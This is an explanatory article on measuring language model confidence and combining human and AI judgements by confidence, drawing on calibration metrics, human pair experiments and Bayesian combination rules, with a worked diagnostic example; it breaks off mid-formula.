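# Whether language model confidence under social pressure supports confidence-weighted human-AI teams

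## What confidence is and how its accuracy is measured

In psychology and machine learning, confidence is an estimate of the probability that an answer is correct, as when a student says she is 90% sure of an exam answer. People making a decision together often settle disagreements by leaning towards whoever is more confident. Designers of human-AI teams apply the same idea to a person working with a large language model, a program such as ChatGPT that learns from text to predict the next word and uses this ability to answer questions.

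Suppose a doctor and a language model are both given the file of a patient with chest pain and breathlessness. The doctor is 70% sure it is pneumonia. The model's answer is a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, with 80% confidence. The team follows the maximum-confidence rule, adopting the answer of its most confident member, and treats the patient for an embolism. If the model had received the doctor's opinion along with the file, and its confidence in an embolism had been 63%, the team would have treated the patient for pneumonia under the same rule.

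The patient and the doctor's opinion are the same in both decisions, so whether the second is better depends on what the 63% means. The doctor's opinion is evidence, and a good adviser would normally consider it, but it already enters the decision through the doctor's own 70%. To judge the case, we need ways to measure how accurate a confidence number is and to work out how much one opinion should change another.

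### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence is calibrated when it matches accuracy, for example when 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. Psychologists have long distinguished the two. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, call discrimination "metacognitive sensitivity" and use "bias" for a general tendency towards high or low confidence.

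A forecaster can have either property without the other. Suppose Ana and Ben give the same answers to ten questions and get seven right. Ana is 70% confident in every answer. Ben is 95% confident in each of the seven right answers and 85% confident in each of the three wrong ones. The table shows their scores on three standard measures.

| | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Expected calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
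|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 95% | 85% | 0.29 | 0.22 | 1 |

Ana is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence is useless for weighting a team's decision because it is 70% on every answer, so a partner can't use it to identify which three answers to override. Under the maximum-confidence rule, the team adopts Ana's answer whenever her partner is less than 70% sure, whether or not she is right. Anyone who knows their average accuracy can achieve the same calibration by reporting that number every time. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) points out that a system that guesses at random between two options and always reports 50% has no calibration error.

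Ben is always more confident in his right answers than in his wrong ones, but his confidence is far too high overall. If he gives a wrong answer at 85% and his partner gives the right one at 80%, a rule that picks the more confident member's answer will pick Ben's. A rule that compares two members' confidence therefore needs numbers that separate right answers from wrong ones and also match how often each member is right.

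Ben's fault is easier to repair. A partner who knew his record could read 95% as "right" and 85% as "wrong", but no relabelling of Ana's constant 70% would show which of her answers were right. Similar repairs exist for language models. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that models trained further on human feedback looked badly miscalibrated, and that a single "temperature" adjustment, which flattens all the model's probabilities by the same formula, largely fixed this on three tests. However, a correction fitted to answers that a model gives alone may fail once the model is shown other people's opinions.

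Expected calibration error (ECE) puts a number on miscalibration. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here N is the number of answers, M the number of bins and B_m the set of answers in bin m. With ten bins of equal width, Ben has seven answers in a bin with a gap of 0.05 and three in a bin with a gap of 0.85, which gives an error of 0.29. With five wider bins, all ten answers fall into one bin, where the average confidence is 0.92 and the accuracy is 0.70. The error shrinks to 0.22, even though Ben's answers and confidence are the same. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) lists this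 dependence on the choice of bins as one of the measure's weaknesses.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{p}_i-y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. On average, a forecaster gets the lowest score by reporting the true probability. The score is the sum of two parts, one that measures calibration and one that measures how well the confidence levels sort the outcomes. Ana and Ben score almost the same, at 0.21 and 0.22, but all of Ana's penalty comes from sorting and all of Ben's from calibration. A Brier score alone therefore doesn't show which of the two faults a forecaster has.

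The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes it as a bet that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with ties counting as half. Ben's seven right and three wrong answers form 21 pairs, and the right answer has the higher confidence in all of them, so his AUROC is 1. Ana's pairs are all ties, so hers is 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence numbers, so adding five points to all of Ben's would not change his score.

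Fleming and Lau stress that AUROC depends partly on how well someone performs the task. A person who guesses blindly between two options is right only by luck, so even perfect self-knowledge could not identify the correct guesses. This matters for the doctor's case because an outside opinion can change a model's accuracy as well as its confidence. A change in AUROC therefore does not necessarily mean the model has become better or worse at judging its own answers.

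### Log-odds and the weight of an opinion

Bayes' rule determines how much new evidence should change a probability. The rule is simplest in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

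*Diagnostic tests performance indices* (Habibzadeh, 2025) works through the case of an 80-year-old man who may have prostate cancer. Before any test, the probability that he has it is 80%, or odds of 4. He then tests positive on a blood test that is positive in 72% of men with the disease and 7% of men without it, a likelihood ratio of 10.3. His new odds are 4 × 10.3 = 41.2, or a probability of 98%.

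Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds of a probability p, the logarithm of p/(1−p), is zero at 50%, positive above and negative below. In the prostate case, the natural log-odds start at 1.39 and the test adds 2.33, for a total of 3.72. Aitken, Nordgaard and colleagues (2018), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, reserve the term "weight of evidence" for the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, because weights in a pair of scales also add up.

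An opinion can be weighed as evidence in the same way as a blood test. For the patient with chest pain, we assume that pneumonia and embolism are the only possible diagnoses and equally likely at the outset, that the doctor and model are both calibrated, and that their errors are unrelated. The model's 80% for an embolism is a log-odds of +1.39. The doctor's 70% for pneumonia is 30% for an embolism, or −0.85. The sum is +0.54, which is a 63% probability of an embolism.

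The model that dropped from 80% to 63% therefore gave the doctor's opinion the right weight. Had it dropped to 50%, the extra 13 points would have been social contamination, a change in confidence that the evidential value of the other party's view does not justify. But the team still treated the patient for pneumonia, the less probable diagnosis given their combined evidence, because the rule compared the doctor's 70% with the model's 63%, which already took the doctor's opinion into account.

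Treating the errors as unrelated is a strong assumption, because the doctor and the model read the same file. If a misleading scan fools both, the sum overstates the evidence their two opinions provide.

### Reading confidence from a language model

Researchers measure a person's confidence by asking, but they have four common methods for a language model, and these can give different numbers for the same answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey by Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), separates black-box methods, which need only the model's text, from white-box methods, which need access to its internal numbers. The difference matters in practice because many companies that sell access to a model do not supply its probabilities.

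Verbal confidence is what the model states in words or numbers when asked. For example, *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) uses a prompt that repeats the question and the model's full response, followed by a request for a score from 0 (completely unsure) to 100 (absolutely certain). Tian and colleagues had the model give a probability either with its answer or in a second round. In other variants, the model chose from phrases such as "almost certain" and "likely", which the researchers converted into probabilities using a survey of 123 people.

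Token-probability confidence is calculated from the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its answer. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in the answer gives the probability of the whole answer. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead. For an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is 0.6. Both measures apply only to a particular wording. When asked who the first US president was, a model may divide its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington", even if it gives almost no probability to any other person. Kadavath and colleagues therefore preferred questions with lettered options.

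Token confidence also depends on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers that five open models had given to questions from four datasets and computed the token probabilities of those same answers in different contexts. The average score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a probability. The ranking of the answers also changed, with AUROC rising from 0.568 to 0.757. Neither context offered the models an opinion. An experimenter who adds a user's view to the prompt and sees token confidence change therefore needs a comparison prompt of similar form without the view, or they may mistake an effect of wording for social influence.

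Agreement over repeated samples measures confidence without using the model's internal numbers. An evaluator asks the model the same question many times, with the usual randomness in its output switched on, and takes the share of runs that end in the most common answer. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, note that this resembles a theory of human confidence in which people feel sure when the candidate answers that come to mind agree. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that the measure is coarse, since five samples can only yield steps of 20 percentage points. It also has a floor, since with four options even random answers agree about a quarter of the time.

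A deeper problem is that a model can give the same answer repeatedly for bad reasons. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) lists reasons such as a memorised shortcut, a common misconception and a preference for options in a certain position. The paper's data come from 53 runners who drew 50 samples per question. When at least 80% of the samples from GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, agreed on a graduate-level science question, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time.

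Kadavath and colleagues introduced the fourth method, P(True). The model first answers the question. It is then shown the question and its proposed answer and must choose whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. The confidence is the probability the model assigns to "(A)". This avoids the problem of wording because the judgement is a single letter. Where the probabilities are unavailable, one can estimate them by repeating the second prompt many times and counting how often the model chooses "(A)". Performance on short questions improved when the prompt also listed several of the model's other attempts.

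The source of the proposed answer can matter in P(True). Kadavath and colleagues note that their models had no explicit way to distinguish their own text from text supplied by someone else. Chat models do have markers that separate the user's turns from the model's, and these markers affect confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that chat models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's.

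### Solo and exposed confidence

All four methods can measure a model's confidence at two moments. Solo confidence is the model's confidence before it sees anyone else's answer. Exposed confidence is its confidence after it sees another person's or model's answer or objection. In the doctor's case, solo confidence was 80% and exposed confidence was 63%.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, made the same comparison for answers. They gave 21 configurations of eight language models 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model first listed possible diagnoses from the case description alone. It then received the description again with a clinician's reasoning added and an instruction to still do its own analysis. The share of runs in which the model's list shared at least three diagnoses with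 the clinician's rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. The solo condition matters because much of the overlap was already there, and only the increase can be an effect of seeing the clinician's reasoning.

The effect of that increase on accuracy depended on the clinician's list. When the list contained the correct diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 percentage points more often on average, and when the list lacked it, they included it 5.4 points less often. Lopez and colleagues add that the gain combines better reasoning with copying, and that the two are hard to separate.

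Confidence can change even when the answer doesn't. Measuring that change requires tracking confidence in a single answer throughout the conversation. If the model in the doctor's case had switched to pneumonia at 65%, comparing that with the earlier 80% would compare confidence in two different diagnoses. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) allows such tracking by defining sample agreement for any answer, not only the most common one, as the fraction of samples that match it.

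Exposed confidence can be tested separately for calibration and for independence from the human's view. To test calibration, one collects the answers that models give at 70% confidence after seeing someone's opinion and counts how many are correct. Accuracy figures can't show independence, so one has to present the same case with different opinions attached and check whether the model's confidence changes. The model that went to 63% is calibrated but not independent. A model that ignored the doctor's opinion and gave every embolism 95%, when only 80% of them were real, would be independent but overconfident.

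## Why human pairs do better when they share confidence

The case for weighting a team's decision by confidence rests largely on experiments with pairs of people. *Optimally interacting minds* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2010) tested pairs on a simple visual task. Two images appeared one after the other for 85 milliseconds each. Both contained six striped patches arranged in a circle, and in one image a single patch had slightly higher contrast than the rest. Participants had to decide which image contained this patch.

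Each participant first answered alone. The partners then saw each other's answers, and if they disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint decision. In most of the experiments, they then learned the correct answer. Bahrami and colleagues scored each person and each pair by sensitivity, which is high if someone can reliably detect small differences in contrast. The table compares the pairs with their better member, the partner with the higher sensitivity.

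| Experiment | Pairs | Talking | Feedback | Result for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Partners of similar sensitivity | 15 | Yes | Yes | Better than its better member |
| 2. Hidden noise in one or both partners' images | 11 | Yes | Yes | Better if both or neither had noise, no reliable gain if only one did |
| 3. No discussion | 14 | No | Yes | No better than its better member |
| 4. No feedback | 11 | Yes | No | Better than its better member |

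In the third experiment, partners saw each other's answers but could not talk. When they disagreed, the computer picked one of them at random to decide for both. Feedback let them learn who was generally more accurate, but that knowledge could at best make a pair as good as its better member. To do better, a pair has to know who is more likely to be right on a particular trial, because the less accurate partner sometimes sees more clearly. The fourth experiment shows that partners can work this out by talking, even if nobody tells them the correct answer.

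### How much a pair can gain

Bahrami and colleagues explained these results with a model in which partners tell each other only their answer and how sure they are. Let c be the true difference in contrast between the two images, positive when the odd patch is in the second. Each person perceives c with some random error. Person 1 perceives x₁, which equals c plus an error with standard deviation σ₁, and answers "second" if x₁ is positive. Smaller errors mean higher sensitivity, so we can write person 1's sensitivity as s₁ = 1/σ₁.

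Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2012), in *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, define the confidence a person communicates as z₁ = x₁/σ₁, the perceived difference divided by the typical size of that person's errors. The sign of z₁ gives the answer and its size gives the confidence. The pair's decision is the sign of z₁ + z₂. When partners disagree, the sum has the sign of the number with the larger absolute value, so the pair always chooses the more confident partner's answer, which makes the model the maximum-confidence rule for two people.

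The pair's sensitivity follows in two steps. Each z has an average of c times that person's sensitivity and a variance of 1. If the two people's errors are independent, the sum has an average of c(s₁ + s₂) and a variance of 2. Dividing the average by the standard deviation, √2, shows that the pair performs like a single person with sensitivity

$$s_{\text{pair}}=\frac{s_1+s_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The pair beats its better member only if the two members' sensitivities, s₁ and s₂, add up to more than √2 times the higher one. The weaker member's sensitivity must therefore be more than about 41% (√2 − 1) of the better member's.

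Below 41%, the better partner should work alone. The reason is that dividing by one's own typical error gives both people's numbers the same amount of noise, so the weaker partner's mistakes count as much as the better partner's. Partners could avoid this if they shared the perceived difference and its reliability separately. They could then multiply each z by that person's sensitivity before adding, and the same calculation gives

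$$s_{\text{pair}}=\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}$$

This sensitivity is never lower than the better partner's. Adding log-odds, as in the case of the doctor and the model, achieves the same sensitivity, because each person's evidence in log-odds is proportional to s × z when the size of the contrast difference is known. Researchers use the same formula to describe how one brain combines sight and touch.

The next table compares these formulas for two pairs. It also includes a pair that settles disagreements by tossing a coin. Bahrami and colleagues take that pair's sensitivity to be the average of its two members' sensitivities.

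| Partners' sensitivities | Coin toss | Better member decides | Shared confidence | Fully shared signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 1 and 0.3 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.92 | 1.04 |

Suppose a person with a sensitivity of 1 is right 75% of the time at a given contrast. Two such people who share confidence will be right 83% of the time. Someone with a sensitivity of 0.3 is right 58% of the time at the same contrast. If this person shares confidence with someone whose sensitivity is 1, the pair will be right 73% of the time, which is worse than the better person alone. If the two fully shared their signals, they would be right 76% of the time.

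The first experiment could not distinguish sharing confidence from sharing full signals, because the two formulas predict nearly the same performance for partners of similar sensitivity. The second experiment could distinguish them. When only one partner's images had noise, pairs did significantly worse than full sharing predicts and about as well as confidence sharing predicts. Most pairs in which one partner had less than 40% of the other's sensitivity did worse than their better member. Bahrami and colleagues acknowledge that partners might instead have shared both contrast and reliability but used them badly. They consider this unlikely because they never observed a pair discussing the two separately.

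### Following the more confident person

If the benefit comes from following whoever is surer, the partners may not need to talk at all. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) had 38 students do the contrast task alone and rate their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%. Koriat then matched students of similar accuracy into 19 pairs, who never worked together, and took the more confident student's answer on each trial. These answers were right 69.9% of the time, compared with an average of 67.8% for the better student in each pair, and they were more accurate than the better student's answers in 18 of the 19 pairs. Choosing the most confident of three students raised accuracy to 71.9%.

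The rule also worked for general knowledge. Koriat asked 60 students which of two European countries had the larger area or population. Using the rule raised accuracy above that of the better members, from 78.4% to 81.4% on area and from 79.7% to 82.0% on population.

Before comparing the ratings, Koriat rescaled them so that every student had the same average confidence and spread. Otherwise, a student who habitually reported 95% would win nearly every disagreement. The results of these two studies followed the same pattern without the rescaling.

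The rule fails on questions that mislead most people. Koriat reanalysed experiments in which students judged which of two irregular lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger. Some items were designed so that most people would choose wrongly. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Majority of students | Better member | More confident answer | Less confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
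| Lines | Right | 81.6% | 85.0% | 77.1% |
| Lines | Wrong | 25.0% | 17.1% | 34.2% |
| Shapes | Right | 83.3% | 86.7% | 81.3% |
| Shapes | Wrong | 28.1% | 22.5% | 29.7% |

On the misleading items, following the less confident student would have worked better. Koriat explains this by proposing that people answer a question by sampling from the clues that come to mind, and feel confident when the clues agree. People with similar experience draw on similar clues. If most of those clues point to the wrong answer, the people who choose it will be more confident than those who choose the right one. For example, when two people disagree about whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney, the surer one is more likely to be wrong. Agreement among a language model's repeated samples can mislead in the same way.

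Someone who can't tell which questions are misleading will still usually gain by following the more confident person, if most people are right on most questions of that kind. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig, quoted in The Psychologist, asked whether any cues could identify the misleading questions in advance.

One might hope that discussion would expose a shared mistake. Koriat (2015), in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One*, tested this with 40 pairs who judged 16 pairs of lines, half of them misleading. Partners answered alone, rated their confidence, and then discussed each item until they agreed. Discussion made them more accurate on the ordinary items and less accurate on the misleading ones, so that overall accuracy was almost unchanged, at 57.7% before and 57.2% after. Their confidence rose on both kinds of item. When a pair's joint answer to a misleading item was wrong, the partners'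 average confidence had risen from 72% before the discussion to 80% after it. Another 40 pairs showed the same pattern on true-or-false geography questions, such as whether Lima is west of Miami. (It isn't.)

The more confident partner's answer won 58% of these pairs' disagreements about lines and 65% of those about geography, so the pairs did not simply obey that partner. Discussion may help more when one person can prove the answer to the other. Koriat describes experiments by Trouche and colleagues in which people given a good argument on a reasoning problem often switched to the correct answer, however confident they had been in the wrong one. Discussion can also help on perceptual tasks. *Does interaction matter?* tested whether the maximum-confidence rule could replace conversation on a visual task, and Koriat reports that the pairs who talked did better than the rule predicted.

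### How partners change each other's confidence

Koriat's rule used confidence from people who had never worked together, but partners in a real team affect each other's confidence as well as their answers. In *The Perceptual and Social Components of Metacognition* (Pescetelli, Rees and Bahrami, 2016), 16 pairs bet up to £1 on their answers to a contrast task, first separately and then jointly. The size of the bets depended on both the visual evidence and whether the partners agreed. Part of the effect of agreement is justified, since an independent second opinion is evidence.

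A partner can also change someone's confidence in ways unrelated to the question. Over many trials, two people's average confidence tends to converge, which psychologists call confidence matching. *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence* (Esmaily, Zabbah and colleagues, 2023) studied this effect in two groups, of 12 and 15 people. Participants judged whether a cloud of moving dots was drifting left or right and reported their confidence. They then saw a partner's answer and confidence, and the more confident answer became the joint decision. Participants believed their partners were human, but a computer generated the partners' responses, which let the experimenters control how confident the partners appeared.

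Participants paired with a highly confident partner became more confident and answered faster, but they were no more accurate. On each trial they answered before seeing the partner's answer, so they were responding to the partner's confidence on earlier trials. This is social contamination, because a partner's usual confidence is not evidence of which way a new set of dots is moving.

Esmaily and colleagues also looked for signs that participants' private uncertainty had changed along with the number they reported. Participants' pupils were smaller between trials when they had a confident partner, which is consistent with feeling less uncertain. Pupil size also varies with effort, surprise and arousal, so this evidence is indirect. Exchanging confidence also affected an electrical brain signal associated with gathering visual evidence.

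When people match a partner's confidence, their private confidence may change in some situations but not in others. *Normative and Informational Confidence Matching* used people's willingness to seek more information as a sign of how sure they privately were. Without feedback, participants matched their partner's confidence and changed how much information they sought. When they had feedback and had to follow a rule for joint decisions, they matched their partner's reported confidence but sought as much information as before, which suggests that their private confidence had not changed.

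Confidence matching can improve a team's decisions if the partners are about equally good. Suppose Carla and Dan are each right 75% of the time, but Carla's confidence averages 65% and Dan's averages 85%. Under the maximum-confidence rule, Dan will win most of their disagreements even though he is no more likely to be right. If both shift to an average of 75%, whoever is surer than usual will win. This has much the same effect as Koriat's rescaling but requires no record of the partners' past answers. Esmaily and colleagues describe matching as a good strategy in a range of realistic conditions, such as when people don't know how reliable their partner is.

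Matching confidence does harm when one partner is much better. If Carla is right 65% of the time and Dan 85%, and their average confidence started at those levels, moving both averages to 75% hides that Dan is usually the one to trust. Carla will then win disagreements she should lose. *Making better decisions in groups* notes that matching blurs differences in ability that group members already find hard to act on.

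*Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures* (Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues, 2015) measured how much people relied on a partner's opinion compared with their own. Participants in Denmark, Iran and China gave the two opinions nearly equal weight whatever the difference in ability, even when they had explicit feedback about that difference or could earn money by making the pair more accurate. In the model of the contrast task, the ideal weight for a partner with 30% of one's own sensitivity is 0.3. Giving that partner a weight of 1 makes the pair perform worse than its better member.

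The experiments with hidden noise could not show this bias clearly, because the noise moved between partners at random and neither could have known whom to discount. Bahrami and colleagues therefore ran a version that gave the less sensitive partner the noisy images throughout. Fifteen pairs who talked did significantly worse than their better member, despite feedback on every trial. Another 15 pairs, who could not talk and shared only a confidence rating on a five-step scale, did about as well as their better member.

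Exchanging numbers is not always better than talking. In a second experiment, where both partners saw equally clear images, pairs who only talked clearly outperformed their better member. Pairs who shared only ratings showed a smaller gain that could have been due to chance, and pairs who did both gained less than those who only talked.

### When a crowd sees its own estimates

Larger groups also become more confident as their members' views converge. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland recorded in 2006. The students were in groups of 12, and each gave five estimates per question. Between rounds, they saw the group's average, everyone's estimates or nothing, depending on the question. They earned money for estimates close to the truth,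 but not for agreeing with each other.

Students who saw other people's estimates moved their own towards them, and the range of estimates in the group narrowed. The error of the group's combined estimate did not fall significantly, but these students became more confident than those who had not seen other people's estimates.

A simple identity shows how people can converge without making the group more accurate. If we measure errors by their squares, then

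$$\text{error of the group's average}=\text{average individual error}-\text{diversity}$$

where diversity is the variance of the estimates. Suppose the truth is 100 and two people guess 70 and 110. Their average is 90, which has a squared error of 100. The individual squared errors average 500, and the diversity is 400. The two people then see each other's guesses and move to 85 and 95. Their individual errors now average only 125, but diversity has fallen to 25, so the average is still 90 and its error is still 100. Each person may reasonably feel surer, because a typical guess is now closer to the truth. But someone who takes the closeness of the two guesses as a sign of accuracy will be misled, since the truth now lies outside their range.

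Lorenz and colleagues also found that the true value moved from the centre of the estimates towards the edge. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* notes, however, that in other experiments seeing other people's opinions improved both individual and group estimates. It links the difference in results to how the estimates are distributed before people see each other's.

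### Conditions for a gain

A pair is most likely to beat its better member when both partners judge privately first, have comparable ability, are more confident when they are right, and make different errors. Judging privately first stops partners from copying each other's answer to that question, but it doesn't remove all influence. Participants in the moving-dots task answered first and still took on their partner's level of confidence.

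The model of confidence sharing assumes that both partners are good at judging their own accuracy, which many people are not. Pescetelli and colleagues tested how much this matters by continually adjusting the contrast so that everyone was right about 71% of the time. Pairs whose members' bets better distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones made better joint decisions and improved more on their average individual result. This correlation is modest evidence because there were only 16 pairs, but it can't be explained by some people seeing better, since accuracy was held constant. Calibration matters too. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* cites a study by Blanchard and colleagues in which working together increased decision errors more in overconfident pairs than in underconfident or well-calibrated ones.

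Choosing the more confident of two answers helps less when both come from the same person, because that person tends to repeat their errors. Koriat had 50 students judge the lines and shapes twice, a week apart, and compared each student's more confident answer with their less confident one. On items that most people got right, the more confident answer was correct 2.7 percentage points more often, compared with 6.6 points when the two answers came from different people. The correlation between two answers was 0.63 for the same student and 0.02 for different people.

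The model can be extended to include shared errors. If the partners' errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of z₁ + z₂ is 2(1 + ρ) instead of 2, and the pair's sensitivity becomes

$$s_{\text{pair}}=\frac{s_1+s_2}{\sqrt{2(1+\rho)}}$$

If two partners are each right 75% of the time, a correlation of 0.5 between their errors reduces the pair's accuracy from 83% to 78%. With that correlation, the weaker partner needs at least 73% of the better partner's sensitivity, instead of 41%, for the pair to beat the better partner alone. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the pair cannot beat the better partner, however good the weaker one is.

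## Rules for combining a person's and a model's answers by confidence

Designers of human-AI teams often collect the person's and the model's answers separately and combine them with a formula, rather than having the two discuss a disagreement until one gives way. As with pairs of people, knowing which member is generally better is not enough for the team to outperform that member. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021) point out in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* that a weighted vote between two members has this limit because the member with the larger weight wins every disagreement.

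We can test several formulas on the patient with chest pain. Working alone, the doctor is 70% sure of pneumonia and the model is 80% sure of an embolism. We again assume that these are the only possible diagnoses and that they are equally likely at the outset.

### Maximum confidence and added log-odds

The maximum-confidence rule chooses embolism here. It needs only the two answers and their confidence numbers, not a record of past cases. But as the example of Carla and Dan showed, a given confidence number has to mean the same thing from both members.

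Adding log-odds takes the same inputs and also the probability p₀ of an embolism before anyone has given an opinion:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\log\frac{p_H}{1-p_H}+\log\frac{p_M}{1-p_M}-\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

Here p_H and p_M are the probabilities that the human and the model give to an embolism. With p₀ at 50%, the last term is zero and the result is the 63% calculated earlier. The sum then always has the same sign as the more confident member's log-odds, so the two rules choose the same answer. But the sum also gives a probability, which matters if the doctor has to decide whether to order another scan.

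The last term matters when one diagnosis is more common. Both members have already taken the base rate into account, so adding their log-odds would count it twice. Suppose only 20% of such patients have an embolism. The doctor's 30% is then above the base rate, so something in the file made her more suspicious of an embolism, even though she still favours pneumonia. The formula gives −0.85 + 1.39 + 1.39 = 1.93, so the team should put the probability of an embolism at 87%, higher than the model's 80%.

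This sum is correct if both members are calibrated and their errors are conditionally independent, meaning unrelated once the true diagnosis is known. If the odds of an embolism started out even and the doctor and the model each put its probability at 80%, the sum would give 94%. But if they always made the same errors, the right figure would still be 80%, because the second opinion would add no information.

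If the members have equal ability and their errors follow a bell curve with correlation ρ, dividing the sum by 1 + ρ corrects for the correlation. A correlation of 0.4 reduces the 94% to 88%, and 0.7 reduces it to 84%. ρ has to be estimated from past cases that both members judged.

### Using a record of the person's errors

People often give no confidence at all, or give numbers that are hard to trust. Kerrigan and colleagues therefore ask the person only for an answer and take its reliability from a confusion matrix, a table of how often the person gives each answer for each true state of affairs. Let φᵢⱼ be the share of cases with true answer j in which the person says i, and let mⱼ be the model's calibrated probability for j. When the person says i, the combined probability of j is

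$$P(j)=\frac{\varphi_{ij}\,m_j}{\sum_k \varphi_{ik}\,m_k}$$

Suppose the doctor has diagnosed pneumonia in 90% of her past patients who had pneumonia and in 20% of those who had an embolism. For this patient, the score for an embolism is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the score for pneumonia is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The probability of an embolism is 0.16/0.34, or 47%, so the team treats the patient for pneumonia.

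The decision changed because the formula uses different information about the doctor. On her record, a pneumonia diagnosis has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 (0.9/0.2), whereas her stated 70% corresponds to only 2.3 (0.7/0.3). The record covers all her pneumonia diagnoses, including those she was certain of, so if she really is less sure than usual today, the confusion matrix gives her too much weight.

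Kerrigan and colleagues tested the method on two collections of photographs that people and image-recognition programs had sorted into categories. For one blurred photograph of a bear, the person answered "dog" and the program assigned "bear" a probability of 86%. Calibration lowered that probability to 78%, and combining it with the person's answer lowered it to 74%. The next table shows error rates for one program on each collection.

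| Photographs | Person | Program | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 categories | 4.62% | 6.10% | 2.85% |
| 16 categories, with added noise | 9.99% | 11.1% | 6.62% |

In both collections, the program was less accurate than the person, but combining their answers still reduced the person's errors by at least a third. A confusion matrix for 16 categories has 256 entries, which would normally take a lot of data to estimate. The researchers initially assumed that people are usually right and then adjusted that assumption to the data, so as few as ten photographs with known answers were enough.

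The method depends on calibration, even though calibrating the program doesn't change its answers. Kerrigan and colleagues made a program's probabilities more or less extreme while keeping its answers fixed. With extreme probabilities, the combination made about as many errors as the program alone, and with very flat ones it made about as many as the person alone. In the doctor's case, for example, if the model had put the probability of an embolism at 99% instead of 80%, the combined probability would have been 96% despite her diagnosis, and she could almost never have overruled the model.

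### Allowing for shared errors

The confusion-matrix formula and the plain sum of log-odds both assume conditional independence. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) drop this assumption and estimate how strongly the person's and the model's judgements are related. In their data, 145 people made 28,997 classifications, sorting noisy photographs into 16 categories and rating their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition programs classified the same photographs.

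In their model, the person and the program each have a hidden score for every category, which measures how strongly the photograph seems to belong there. Each score is an average plus a random deviation:

$$\lambda_H=\mu_H+\sigma_H\,\varepsilon_H,\qquad \lambda_M=\mu_M+\sigma_M\,\varepsilon_M$$

The deviations ε_H and ε_M follow a joint normal distribution with standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of ρ, and σ_H and σ_M scale them. The means μ_H and μ_M each take one value for the correct category and another for all the others. The further apart a member's two values are, the better that member recognises the photographs. The correlation ρ measures how strongly the two members' scores vary together for reasons other than which category is correct.

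The person usually chooses the category with the highest score, and cut-off points convert that score into a confidence rating of low, medium or high. The program's scores appear directly in its probabilities. Steyvers and colleagues fit these quantities to photographs with known answers. For a new photograph, a computer infers the probability of each category from the person's answer and confidence rating and the program's probabilities.

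The estimated correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a program, about 0.7 between two people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two programs. People and programs thus made more independent errors than two members of the same kind. For equal spread σ, Steyvers and colleagues show that the accuracy of a mixed pair rises with

$$r_{HM}=\frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{a_H^2+a_M^2-2\rho\,a_Ha_M}{1-\rho^2}}$$

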